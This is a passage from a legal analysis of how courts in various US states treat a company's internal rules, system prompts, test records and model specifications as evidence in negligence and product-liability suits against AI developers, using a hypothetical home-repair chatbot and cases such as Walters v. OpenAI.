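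Michigan used to be close to Virginia in excluding a company's own rules from evidence. *Internally Yours* (Stowers, 2011) traces the argument for exclusion to a 1904 case in which a streetcar collided with a fire engine after exceeding its company's limit of four miles an hour past fire stations. Stowers, a lawyer writing for retailers, already thought the argument was getting harder to make. In *Meyers v Rieck* (2022), a medical case, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected automatic exclusion. A nursing home's standing order required staff to call a doctor immediately if a patient vomited more than once in 24 hours. A nurse waited 20 to 30 minutes after the second episode, could not reach the doctor and went on his break. The patient died. The court held that the order could not itself set the standard of care, but that jurors could see it if it met the usual tests for evidence and the judge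 told them it was not the standard.

The court had a good reason for refusing to treat the order as the standard. If private rules set the legal standard, an organisation could choose the terms of its own liability to others. A nursing home, for example, could reduce what it owed its patients by writing an undemanding order.

### Whether strict rules leave careful companies worse off

The policy argument behind all these decisions predates them. In an 1898 Minnesota case that the Supreme Court of Virginia quoted at length in *Godsey*, the judges complained that the more careful a man is in adopting rules, "the worse he is off," so it would be in his interest to adopt none. The Texas Supreme Court relied on a 1982 federal opinion with a similar complaint, that liability for failing to meet one's own high standards would "unfairly penalize health care providers who strive for excellence."

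This view rests partly on fairness. Suppose two shops each move a fourteen-year-old tyre to the front of a customer's truck, and only one of them has a ten-year limit. Both trucks then crash in the same way, but only the shop with the limit has given the customer's lawyer a damaging document. That looks unfair if jurors treat the limit as the law, but less so if they use it to decide what the shop knew, because a shop that set a limit may well have understood the danger better than one that never considered it.

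If a reasonable shop would have refused the work, both shops were negligent, even though one had no rule against it. Lax rules therefore give a company an advantage in evidence but do not lower its legal duty. That advantage could still decide cases, since a jury may find it much easier to condemn a company that ignored its own limit than one that never set a limit.

The other part is a prediction that companies will respond by writing fewer rules. The courts in these cases offered no data for it, and *Wright* is a reason to doubt it. If shops write spill rules partly to look tidy and protect their stock, they will want those rules whatever a jury may later read. The prediction is more plausible for a rule that serves only as an extra margin of safety, which a company could drop or replace with something vaguer. A system prompt falls between these cases, because the business needs it to steer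 the model but has some freedom over how specific to make it.

*Godsey* also compared private rules to repairs made after an accident, which courts often refuse to admit as proof of earlier carelessness. The comparison works for incentives, since excluding either kind of evidence is meant to avoid discouraging precautions. It works poorly for relevance, because a company that repairs a step after someone falls may have learned of the danger from the fall, whereas a company that wrote a rule beforehand had already considered the danger.

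### Deciding that a rule is stricter than the law

New York's approach seems to address the fairness problem, because it protects only companies that set stricter rules than the law required. But to decide whether a rule was stricter than reasonable care, a judge must first decide what reasonable care was, which is normally the jury's job. In *Gilson* the judges had at least decided beforehand that an opera house has no duty to escort an infirm patron to his seat, which made the flashlight rule stricter almost by definition. The one dissenter would have left the whole question to a jury. The majority in *Branham* declared that the aisle checks exceeded the legal duty without comparing them with what other cinemas did.

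*Discount Tire* was easier in this respect because the family's own expert had conceded the point. AI cases will rarely be so simple, because there is little settled practice to compare a developer's rule with. A judge may conclude that a precaution is extraordinary because competitors do not take it, but that would make industry custom decisive, contrary to *The T.J. Hooper*.

Excluding a company's rules can also remove evidence on matters other than the standard of care. Justice McGuire, dissenting in *Branham*, agreed that the aisle checks could not define what the cinema owed its customers, but thought they could help show what it knew. If an employee checked every 15 minutes and Branham was away for eight, the chance that someone had walked past during her absence was slightly better than even. With checks every 20 minutes and an absence of seven, it fell to about one in three. The majority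 answered that nobody had proved that the checks took place that day, or how long the boy had been sitting there. That reply was fair on the facts, but it did not address McGuire's distinction between what a company knew and what it owed. A schedule of regular patrols is likewise evidence that patrols are feasible, even if the law does not require them.

A judge can try to satisfy both sides with a limiting instruction, which tells jurors that they may use a piece of evidence for one purpose only. In the cinema case, a judge could have let jurors consider the patrol schedule in deciding whether an employee saw the boy, while telling them that the law did not require patrols every 15 minutes and that missing the schedule was not negligence in itself. Branham would still have had her evidence of notice. McGuire thought the cinema would be entitled to an instruction along these lines. Michigan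 now requires a similar but looser caution, because jurors there may also consider a company's rule in deciding what the standard of care is.

Jurors have a harder task when a company's rule can be used as evidence of the standard of care but not to establish it. The Michigan Supreme Court recognised that these two uses can be difficult to tell apart, and required a caution for this reason. Experiments could test whether jurors can keep to the distinction.

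### The home-repair chatbot in six states

The user who suffered the shock wants jurors to see the system prompt that banned directions for live wiring. The likely results differ by state:

| State | Would jurors see the prompt? | What would hold the user back |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Yes | The judge could not call it evidence of what the company recognised as ordinary care |
| Michigan | Probably | The judge would have to warn jurors that it is not the standard |
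| Texas | Probably | The user would probably need an expert who relies on more than the prompt |
| Florida | Probably | The user would need other evidence of the standard of care |
| New York | Only if the judge thinks it asks no more than reasonable care | The company would point out that none of its rivals has such a rule |
| Virginia | No | The user would have to prove carelessness without it |

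A user whose only evidence is the prompt will probably lose in most of these states. The case could succeed in any of them if the user also has test results showing that the model often ignored the ban, and an expert who can explain how a cheap filter would have blocked the answer. Test results record what the company found out, so even Virginia's bar on private rules does not obviously cover them. The choice of state matters most in cases between these extremes, where the other evidence is weak and jurors might find for the user only if they read the ban.

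In New York, both sides would be in odd positions, with the company arguing that its own safety rule requires more than anyone could reasonably expect and the user arguing that the rule is quite ordinary. The word "never" would help the company, since the court in *Lesser* objected to similarly absolute wording. The user could answer that the ban is far more specific than an order to take every precaution, but the opera house's flashlight rule was specific too.

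McGuire's point about notice also applies to an escalation rule. Suppose the company required staff to review flagged conversations every ten minutes, and this user's conversation had been open and flagged for half an hour before the accident. A New York judge might well decide that reasonable care did not require such frequent reviews. But if the user could show that staff were following the schedule that day, it would still suggest that an employee had seen the conversation before the accident.

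Publishing the rules could also change the result. Virginia's courts stressed that the injured people had not known of the rules, and in *Prince v. New York City Housing Authority* a New York court refused to base liability on a stricter internal rule "at least where there is no showing of detrimental reliance". A user who had read the same ban in a published model specification and trusted the chatbot because of it would have an argument in both states that Godsey and Gilson lacked. Without such reliance, Virginia's exclusion would also prevent the company from showing jurors the ban as proof that it had taken care.

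## The view that good records protect a careful developer

Virginia is unusual in stopping a company from relying on its own rules. In most states a developer can show jurors its instructions, its test results and its reasons for launching a system. Some researchers think the benefit of this evidence to a careful developer outweighs the risk it creates.

Their argument fits the way negligence trials work. Jurors have to decide, often years later, whether people acted sensibly given what they knew at the time. By then some of the engineers will have left, and those who remain have an incentive to remember being careful. A log that staff kept before the accident is easier to believe. Suppose the home-repair company put 5,000 questions about live wiring to its chatbot before launch, found four dangerous answers, added a filter that caught three of them, and recorded why it considered the remaining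 risk acceptable. A rival that did the same work but kept no records would have to rely on its employees' memories to prove it.

### What compliance is worth in technology cases

Hurwitz and Lu's survey is the broadest evidence on how courts treat a defendant that followed the rules. They searched the legal database Westlaw for terms such as "industry standard" near words such as "liability", read the results by hand, and kept the decisions that substantively discussed why a standard mattered. They summarised the cases and outlined the analysis themselves, then had ChatGPT look for further patterns as it drafted. They also tested its reliability, for example by telling it that at least one citation was wrong and asking it to find one. At least one error survived their revisions. A footnote merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York case that the paper cites separately elsewhere, so a lawyer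 should check any citation before using it.

A bigger limitation is that the survey covers only reported decisions. It leaves out suits that plaintiffs' lawyers dropped after reading the company's test logs, and suits that companies settled because their logs were damning. Records may matter most in those cases. The survey is also more useful for identifying the kinds of argument that courts accept than for measuring how often careful defendants win.

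Hurwitz and Lu's main finding is that compliance is almost never conclusive and noncompliance is rarely enough on its own, which gives a careful developer modest help. In *Jablonski v. Ford* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court treated compliance with regulations and industry standards as something jurors may consider, but held that it does not rule out liability. A federal court in Georgia took the same approach to international machinery standards in *Bhoodai*, calling them "one of the factors". Hurwitz and Lu find that when courts do give compliance a lot of weight, the plaintiff often has no concrete alternative design and no other evidence of unreasonable danger. Compliance therefore helps most when the plaintiff's case is already weak. Plaintiffs who overcome it tend to show that the standard was too weak or did not address the risk that injured them.

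The other half of the finding may matter more to a company deciding whether to write a strict rule. If failing to meet a standard rarely loses a case by itself, a developer that sets a strict rule and occasionally breaks it has less to fear than the Minnesota judges of 1898 thought.

Records of care are less useful against a product liability claim. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) that a manufacturer may not use compliance with regulations or industry standards to defend a design under the state's risk-utility test, because such evidence "does not prove any characteristic of the product". The evidence concerns the maker's conduct, and in Pennsylvania a design can be defective however careful the maker was. California's Supreme Court was more permissive in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018). It let jurors consider industry custom when judging whether a safer design was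 feasible and what it would cost, but not as proof that the maker had been careful. Outside standards are largely irrelevant to a manufacturing defect, because courts compare the product with the maker's own plan. A few legislatures have given compliance more force through safe harbours, statutes that shield a company that meets set conditions or presume that it was careful.

### Punitive damages

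Compliance protects defendants better against punitive damages, the money a court awards on top of compensation to punish conduct such as consciously disregarding a known danger. A company that worked to meet a recognised safety standard is hard to describe as indifferent to safety. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts generally reject punitive awards when the defendant complied with relevant standards. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a federal court in Georgia dismissed before trial a punitive damages claim over a forklift that met both an industry standard and federal workplace rules. In *Drabik v. Stanley-Bostitch* (1993), a federal appeals court counted compliance as a reason not to let the jury consider punitive damages.

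The same reasoning can hurt a defendant. Some courts have treated a failure to adopt known private safety guidance as support for punitive damages.

These decisions concern outside standards written by regulators or industry committees. None of them protected a company merely because it had followed its own rule, and a jury might suspect that such a company had chosen an easy one. The decision closest to involving an internal record is *Lopez v. Three Rivers* (2000), in which the Missouri Supreme Court rejected punitive damages partly because an electricity cooperative had taken legal advice that no statute required certain markings. The advice was evidence that the cooperative had at least asked whether the markings were required. A developer's record of asking whether a launch was safe, and of acting on the answer, should help in the same way. But an internal warning that executives read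 and ignored would be among the best evidence a plaintiff could have.

A developer can make an internal rule more persuasive by basing it on an outside standard, but that reliance can also be used against the developer. In *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck* (2013), the company's own documents referred to federal and industry safety standards. This supported an inference that the company regarded the standards as relevant, even though the parties disputed whether they formally applied. An AI developer that cites the federal government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework throughout its safety plan would struggle to convince a jury that the framework was irrelevant to its product.

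### Walters v. OpenAI

Evidence of error-reduction work helped an AI developer win the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not open it. After he tried several more times, it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was false.

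Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ended the case without a trial on 19 May 2025. She gave three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). One was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT's replies to him had included statements that it could not access the internet and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. Another was that Walters had suffered no damage, which he admitted at his deposition.

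The remaining ground, fault, bears directly on the standard of care. Walters had to prove at least ordinary negligence, which Georgia defamation law measures against a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience normal in its profession. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge, who found "no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher" in OpenAI's position would have used, and none that OpenAI had fallen short of them. OpenAI's expert, Dr. White, testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model invents) and called its efforts industry-leading. Walters offered nothing to rebut this.

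According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer told the court that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up random falsehoods about people. The judge replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise a developer would be strictly liable for every false output, no matter how hard it had worked to prevent errors.

Walters needed evidence of something specific that OpenAI should have done. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) describes a brief in which a New York University law clinic urged the judge to ask whether a different design could have prevented the false statement. An expert who could describe such a design, or explain how other developers prevent their models from generating false accusations of crimes, might have made the case much closer.

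Accounts of the ruling differ in how much they credit OpenAI. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* attributes to the court the statement that OpenAI "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT", citing its error reduction and repeated warnings. A commentator for the think tank AEI reads the ruling the same way and expects it to encourage other developers to make similar efforts. Goldman's extracts focus more on what Walters failed to prove. This narrower reading is safer, and under it the ruling is of little use to a developer facing a plaintiff who has hired a good expert.

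The ruling also has limited reach. It comes from a trial court, so it binds no other court, and Goldman thinks little can be learned from such a weak case. He also points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets its own industry standard and so will nearly always meet it, while smaller developers may not. In an injury case, the plaintiff could cite *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that the whole industry is lagging. That argument is harder to make under Georgia defamation law, where the standard is the skill normal in the profession.

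Warnings may also count for less when someone is physically hurt. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things and could check its output against the real complaint, but the home-repair user asked the chatbot because they did not know how to replace a socket. OpenAI has still relied on its written terms in its answer to the Raine suit, which concerns a death.

*Walters* supports the view that a developer should be able to prove its safety work. It offers much less support for writing strict internal rules, because the evidence the judge credited was public warnings and an expert's account of how OpenAI had trained its models.

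### The comparison with nuclear power and aviation

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious version of the argument in *Catastrophic Liability*. They claim that thorough safety documentation makes AI development safer and reduces liability for responsible developers. They take the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* to mean that voluntary standards already have some legal force, so a developer that documents how it met those standards should be easier to defend. They support the claim with case studies of nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity.

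The nuclear study has the most direct evidence. It relies on research by Decker and Rauhut, who developed a template for good governance at nuclear operators. Under the template, operators actively look for new risks, keep records that outsiders can follow, adopt the industry's best practices and make particular people accountable for prevention. Decker and Rauhut consulted judges, attorneys and insurers. Kierans and colleagues report that this work "confirmed" that such documentation can significantly reduce liability and make insurance and finance easier to get.

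It is too strong to call this view confirmed. Judges and insurers are well placed to predict how a court would react to good records, but the nuclear study cites no lawsuit that an operator won because of its documentation. Nuclear operators' liability is also unusual because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps it at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap also protects operators with poor records, so low liability across the industry would not be evidence that good records protect operators.

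In aviation, the DO-178C standard requires developers to document software throughout its life so that regulators can trace and audit it. Kierans and colleagues write that such requirements helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability, but cite no case or figure. Aviation is also a poor test of whether keeping records voluntarily helps a developer, since every competitor has to keep them. By the paper's own description, the other two studies mainly address different problems. The healthcare study is about who is responsible when an AI system contributes to a human decision, and the cybersecurity study is about monitoring, disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities.

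The case studies make it plausible that documentation improves safety, and a company that has fewer accidents will face fewer claims. They do not establish that a developer with documentation does better in court than an equally careful one without it. Their legal premise is that a voluntary framework helps define reasonable care. If that is true, a developer's detailed records will also help a plaintiff find where it departed from the framework.

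### A policy that nobody follows

A common objection is that a policy nobody follows is worse than none. In the nuclear study, Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where officials and operators followed formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted, a habit the researchers called "strategic overlooking". The extensive paperwork may have made the problems easier to ignore.

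If a company ignored its own policy, a plaintiff can use the policy to prove what the company knew, rather than having to find that proof elsewhere. Hurwitz and Lu expect plaintiffs to attack policies that cover too little as well as policies the company didn't follow. Their example is the maker of a companion chatbot for young people whose governance process never dealt with conversations about self-harm.

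Whether this leaves the company worse off depends on how easily the plaintiff could prove the danger without the policy. Everyone knows live wiring can kill, so the home-repair company would gain little by having no rule about it. Without a rule, it would also face the question, which Hurwitz and Lu expect in negligence cases, of whether it had "a defensible safety process at all". The objection is much stronger for an obscure risk, such as a tendency to give worse electrical advice late in very long conversations. If the only evidence that the company knew of this tendency is a rule that staff ignored, the rule could well decide the case.

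Still, the objection is a reason to follow a policy or change it, and a company can do either without giving up written rules. A developer that finds a rule unworkable can record why and replace it with one that staff will follow. If the change was sensible and came before the accident, the developer is in a better position than if it had left an ignored rule in place, and probably better than if it had no rule.

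### What makes a record persuasive

A developer that relies on a document has to prove it was in force when the harm occurred. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a federal case in Michigan, experts analysed later editions of the national electrical safety code, and the court found it odd that evidence was lacking on whether the equipment complied when it was installed. The home-repair company would need a record of both the prompt and the model in use on the day of the harm, since an instruction that one model follows reliably may fail with the next.

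The record also has to show that someone checked the staff and the system against the document. A certificate may not be enough to show this. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how an organisation identifies risks, tests systems and monitors incidents, but a company could meet it and still run a chatbot that ignores its wiring ban. Hurwitz and Lu expect disputes over such standards to depend on documentation, audit trails and expert interpretation. The expert has to apply the standard to the facts. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), a federal court in New Jersey excluded an expert who had listed the applicable standards in his report without applying them. For the home-repair company, the useful evidence would be the 5,000 test questions, the answers, and the name of the person who reviewed them.

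The rules of evidence favour records that staff made as part of their ordinary work. A company cannot use the hearsay exception for an opponent's statements to introduce its own, so it will usually rely on the exception for business records. That exception, Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6), covers records that someone with knowledge made at or near the time of the events, as a regular practice. A test log can easily qualify, but a report commissioned after the accident for the company's defence usually will not.

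Finally, the company has to explain its departures from the document, preferably in writing and at the time. Suppose engineers switched off the wiring filter for two days because it was blocking harmless questions about battery-powered doorbells, and the accident happened on the second day. A note giving the reason, the extra monitoring they put in place and the planned repair date would let jurors judge the decision as the engineers saw it. Without the note, the company would be asking jurors to trust an explanation it first gave after being sued. But the user's lawyer would also learn from the note that the filter was off, who had decided to switch it off, and that they knew what it was for.

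## The view that liability rewards silence unless records are compulsory

The user's lawyer can quote the note about the switched-off filter only because staff wrote it. Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits therefore discourage companies from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their products, and that changing the liability rules is unlikely to fix this. On this view, the law should require AI developers to look for dangers before anyone gets hurt.

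The argument is weaker for system prompts, which a business needs anyway, than for studies of how often the model fails to follow them. The documents most likely to go unwritten are therefore test reports, risk reviews and accounts of near misses, which are also the records a careful developer would most want to show a jury.

### How an investigation helps the plaintiff

A company that investigates a risk may produce evidence that its product can cause the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. The investigation is also evidence that the company knew about the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan accepts that the company can cite the same investigation as proof of care, but thinks the record also creates "attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys". After the first bad result, the company still has a reason not to study the result closely, tell anyone or run further tests.

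Lawsuits are only part of the reason companies stay silent, since a company that publicises a danger may lose customers even if nobody sues. In many industries, regulators counter this pressure. Federal agencies can demand tests of chemicals or recalls of cars, for example. Ramakrishnan writes that AI development has no such regime. This slightly overstates the case, because the same article cites new California and New York statutes that require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents.

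Ramakrishnan finds the problem especially worrying in AI because the companies that build the leading models have so much of the expertise. If a developer decides not to run a test, there may be nobody else who can. The argument assumes only that developers are not much more selfless than other makers of dangerous products.

### Toxic chemicals

The argument comes from older writing about toxic products. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) considered people who develop cancer or another disease decades after exposure to a chemical. To win a lawsuit, they need scientific research showing that the chemical can cause their disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, they usually have no case. Wagner called this "immunity for ignorance".

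Manufacturers that test their products are not reliably rewarded for it. Some courts protect a company whose research met the best standard of its day, but plaintiffs can often choose a court that doesn't. A jury may also decide that the testing fell slightly short. The company then loses its protection, and the plaintiff can use any bad results against it.

Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, a figure based on a 1984 study by the National Research Council. This fits the theory but does not show that liability rules caused the gap. Testing is expensive, and Wagner also blamed markets and regulators for failing to demand it. As far as Wagner could tell, nobody had measured the effect of liability rules on this kind of testing. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023), Wagner later argued that many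 companies had gone beyond neglecting research and reduced their legal responsibility by controlling what researchers studied and published.

Wagner's point about causation does not carry over easily to chatbots, because it was limited to diseases that appear late and have many possible causes. The home-repair user felt the shock at once, and a log of the conversation would show what the chatbot had told them. But the company still has a reason to avoid finding out that its model sometimes ignores the ban on live wiring, since the log would not show whether the company already knew.

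### An invented example

Suppose the home-repair company suspects that its chatbot gives worse wiring advice late in long conversations. A written review would cost $20,000 and lead to changes that reduce the chance of a $10 million accident from 2% to 1.5%. If the accident happens without a review, the company has a 40% chance of being liable for $10 million. If it happens after a review, the user's lawyer can prove that the company knew of the problem and launched anyway, so the chance of liability rises to 60% and punitive damages double the award. These figures are invented and leave out legal fees and lost sales.

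| Situation | Chance of accident | Chance of liability after an accident | Award | Expected liability | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2% | 40% | $10 million | $80,000 | None | $80,000 |
| Written review | 1.5% | 60% | $20 million | $180,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| No review, and the court treats this as reckless | 2% | 90% | $20 million | $360,000 | None | $360,000 |

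In the first two rows, silence saves the company $120,000. Yet the review is worth doing, because it costs $20,000 and reduces the expected harm by $50,000. In the third row, the court treats the missing review as reckless, and the company saves $160,000 by writing one.

After an accident, the silent company expects to pay $4 million (40% of $10 million), while the company with a review expects to pay $12 million. Reviewing becomes cheaper only when the penalty for having no record raises the silent company's expected payment above $10 million.

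The example also shows where this view differs from Kierans and colleagues' optimism about documentation. If the review left the chance of liability at 40% and brought no punitive damages, both choices would cost $80,000, and any improvement in the company's chances in court would make the review the cheaper choice. The review could also save money by preventing more accidents, but with the less favourable legal figures in the table, it would have to cut the chance of an accident from 2% to below 0.5%.

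The invented figures therefore describe a company that found a danger and only partly fixed it. A company that removed the danger would have much less to fear from its own review. But before starting a review, a company can't be sure it could afford to remove whatever danger it finds.

### Strict liability

One possible solution is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. A plaintiff would no longer need the company's records to prove negligence, so the company would seem to have less reason to avoid making them. On the invented figures, the company would expect to pay $200,000 if it stayed silent and $170,000 if it wrote a review, including the cost of the review, so it would choose to write one.

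Ramakrishnan thinks this solves only part of the problem at best, because jurors who learn that a company knew of a danger can still award punitive damages or larger sums for pain and suffering. If the review led jurors to double the award in 60% of cases, the company's cost would rise to $260,000 and silence would again be cheaper. Silence is cheaper whenever the chance of a doubled award is above 20%. A legislature could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan considers that a serious drawback, since compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to take care.

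Strict liability could also make companies more eager to hide the cause of an accident. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can run it. If customers instead use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can log what they do. A victim of a cyberattack may be able to use those logs to trace the attack to the model, but tracing it to a published model would be much harder. The developer might therefore prefer to publish, even if that is more dangerous. Under negligence law, it would at least have to consider that jurors might find the choice careless, but strict liability removes that deterrent.

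Under negligence law, a company's lawyers can also tell executives that careful testing might save the company from a ruinous judgment. They can't say this under strict liability, because careful testing is no defence once the harm has happened. Ramakrishnan concludes only that each rule discourages investigation in its own way, not that negligence solves the problem.

### Failing to look can be negligent

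The best reply to Ramakrishnan is that companies can already be held liable for failing to look for dangers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case that Wagner quotes, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer "has a duty to test and inspect his product" and that the amount of testing must match the possible danger. In *International Harvester v. Sharoff* (1953), another federal appeals court held that a truck maker should have run available tests that would have revealed a hidden flaw, because the failure of a part could do serious harm.

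The reply is strong in the case of the home-repair company. The danger is so obvious that a jury could easily find that a careful company would have tested its chatbot's advice. The company couldn't defend itself by saying it never knew the model was unreliable, because the user would be complaining that it should have found out. A 40% chance of liability may well be too low for a company that did nothing.

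But a finding of ordinary negligence may not be enough. Suppose juries held the silent company liable 90% of the time but awarded only compensation. Silence would cost $180,000, which is $20,000 less than the review. On these figures, the reply works only if courts also award punitive damages for failing to investigate.

Courts have sometimes come close to penalizing companies for not knowing their products' dangers. In *Hopkins v. Dow Corning* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages for a woman with silicone breast implants. There was evidence that the company had rushed the implants' development and tested them inadequately, but also that it had ignored what it knew about harm to health, so the case does not show that ignorance alone would have led to the same award.

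The user must also prove causation, which means showing that the accident would probably not have happened if the company had done the review. In 10,000 launches like the invented one, 200 would end in an accident without a review and 150 with one. The review would have prevented only a quarter of the accidents, so a user who complained only about the missing review would fail the usual "more likely than not" test. The user would do better to identify a specific precaution, such as a filter, that a review would have led the company to adopt and that would have blocked the answer.

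Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and no evidence showed how. California's Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof on causation to the hotel. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a chemical plant had released toxic substances without recording them. A Missouri appeals court excused gaps in the neighbours' proof because the company's conduct had made better proof impossible.

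These decisions would help the home-repair user, but both defendants had also broken public safety rules. The hotel had ignored repeated notices from a county inspector, and the chemical company had disregarded regulations requiring it to monitor and report its releases. A court may be less willing to help a plaintiff when no law required the missing record. The cases therefore support both Ramakrishnan's conclusion and the reply to it, since failing to keep a record is much riskier when the law requires one.

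### Proposals to penalise ignorance

Several scholars have proposed liability rules that would put companies without records at a disadvantage. Wagner proposed that courts presume a chemical caused the plaintiff's illness if the manufacturer had not done minimal testing, leaving the manufacturer to prove otherwise. A manufacturer that had tested comprehensively and found its product safe would be immune from suit. Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* (1997) went further, proposing that plaintiffs have to prove only exposure, an injury of a kind the substance might cause, and inadequate testing or warning. Managers, directors and shareholders could also be personally liable.

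Pierce, in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (1998), agreed that the existing rules deter testing but thought both proposals would be worse. The proposals would require courts to decide how much testing is enough, and Pierce expected courts to rule against many companies that had tested adequately. Testing costs ranged from less than $10,000 for the cheapest useful test of a chemical to an estimated $231 million for the tests of a new drug. Even a drug maker that did everything the Food and Drug Administration required might not satisfy a court. Pierce gave the example of a cancer patient who drank orange juice and coffee every morning. Because both contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals, the patient could sue the sellers. They would struggle to prove that their products were harmless or that they had tested them enough.

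The objection is at least as serious for AI. An expert could tell the jury that the home-repair company should have used 50,000 test questions instead of 5,000, in several languages and at the end of long conversations. Without an agreed minimum, a developer that had made a reasonable effort could also face a heavy penalty for inadequate testing.

Other proposals try to avoid the dispute over causation. Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, would treat the failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, so a court could order testing before anyone proved an injury. According to Bernstein (2005), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons from 'An American Tragedy'*, Berger and Aaron Twerski proposed letting patients who cannot prove that a drug injured them recover damages for losing the chance to make an informed choice. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, examines offering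 AI companies immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure.

### Why Ramakrishnan wants regulation before harm

Ramakrishnan suggests penalties of this kind for AI developers too. A legislature could make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if the developer had not tried to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for the risk. Directors and officers could be personally liable after a catastrophe for failing to hire such experts. These measures would push the company towards the third row of the table, where silence is expensive.

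Ramakrishnan still doubts they would be enough. Most of them apply only after someone has suffered harm and won a case. They are also weaker when the harm is more than the developer could ever pay for. Once a company faces claims that would bankrupt it, further losses matter less to its owners, and it may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

In a 2024 article for the *Wall Street Journal*, Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 Ramakrishnan thought these capabilities were emerging, and concluded that the law must require leading developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and that independent experts or officials would need the power to check that the developers had done so properly.

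In the invented example, a legal duty to carry out the review would remove the cheaper option of silence. The company would still have a reason to ask easy questions and describe the answers vaguely, which is why the independent check matters. The duty must also apply before a company finds anything alarming. Wagner (2004) warned that regulation can itself reward ignorance if it lets companies choose whether to assess their risks and then places extra burdens on those that do. An AI law would have this flaw if it imposed strict controls on models their developers had found dangerous but let developers decide whether to test.

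## Whether a specification or prompt defines the product or only guides it

A developer can use its careful testing and review to defend against a negligence claim, but not against a claim of a manufacturing defect, where a product departs from its maker's own plan. If a system prompt or model specification is the plan for a chatbot, every harmful answer that breaks it could be a defect. If the document only describes an aim for a system known to make mistakes, a broken instruction is only some evidence of bad design or careless staff.

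Suppose the home-repair chatbot, despite the company's testing and filtering, still gives directions for live wiring once in every 5,000 relevant questions. In a negligence case, the company can argue that this rate is low and that it had already taken every inexpensive precaution, but in a manufacturing defect case the rate is irrelevant. If users ask 100,000 such questions a year, about 20 answers will include those directions, and the company would have to pay for any injuries they cause.

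### The document as the plan

The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial over Ledesma's pickup and held that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from Ford's "specifications or planned output". A plaintiff could easily describe an AI model's specification as planned output. Statutes in Ohio and New Jersey give plaintiffs another argument, because they define a manufacturing defect to include a departure from the manufacturer's performance standards.

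OpenAI's account of its Model Spec also helps plaintiffs. The company says the document describes how it intends its models to behave, and it trains them to follow it. But OpenAI has said that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Anthropic similarly acknowledges in its constitution that training is imperfect and that a model may not turn out as described.

Admitting that the process makes mistakes is a weak defence by itself. A drinks company that knows a few of its bottles will have hairline cracks is still liable when one explodes. Liability without fault for manufacturing defects exists largely to cover errors that careful makers can't eliminate.

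The developer's better argument is that a cracked bottle differs from the other bottles, while all users of the home-repair chatbot get the same model and prompt. The model that gave one user dangerous steps had refused thousands of similar requests. Its answers vary partly because the software is designed to select words with some randomness. The chatbot is more like a car model in which every car's brakes fail once in 5,000 stops, which lawyers would normally call a design defect.

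The way developers build models supports this argument. Ramakrishnan describes the main stage of training as an automated trial-and-error search that finds a model's weights rather than designing them. A specification is therefore more like a requirement that a car stop within 40 metres than a drawing of the brakes. It gives engineers a target, but they have no blueprint of the correct weights to compare with the finished model.

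Ramakrishnan thinks a system prompt "can plausibly be regarded as part of the model's design", and gives the example of a prompt that puts great weight on pleasing the user and so encourages the model to endorse a user's delusions. That prompt is a dangerous component, but it does not follow that a prompt is also the plan against which a court should check every answer. Where the prompt is faultless but the model has a hidden dangerous tendency, Ramakrishnan thinks asking jurors about an alternative design would confuse them. The real complaint in such a case is that the developer tested the model too little.

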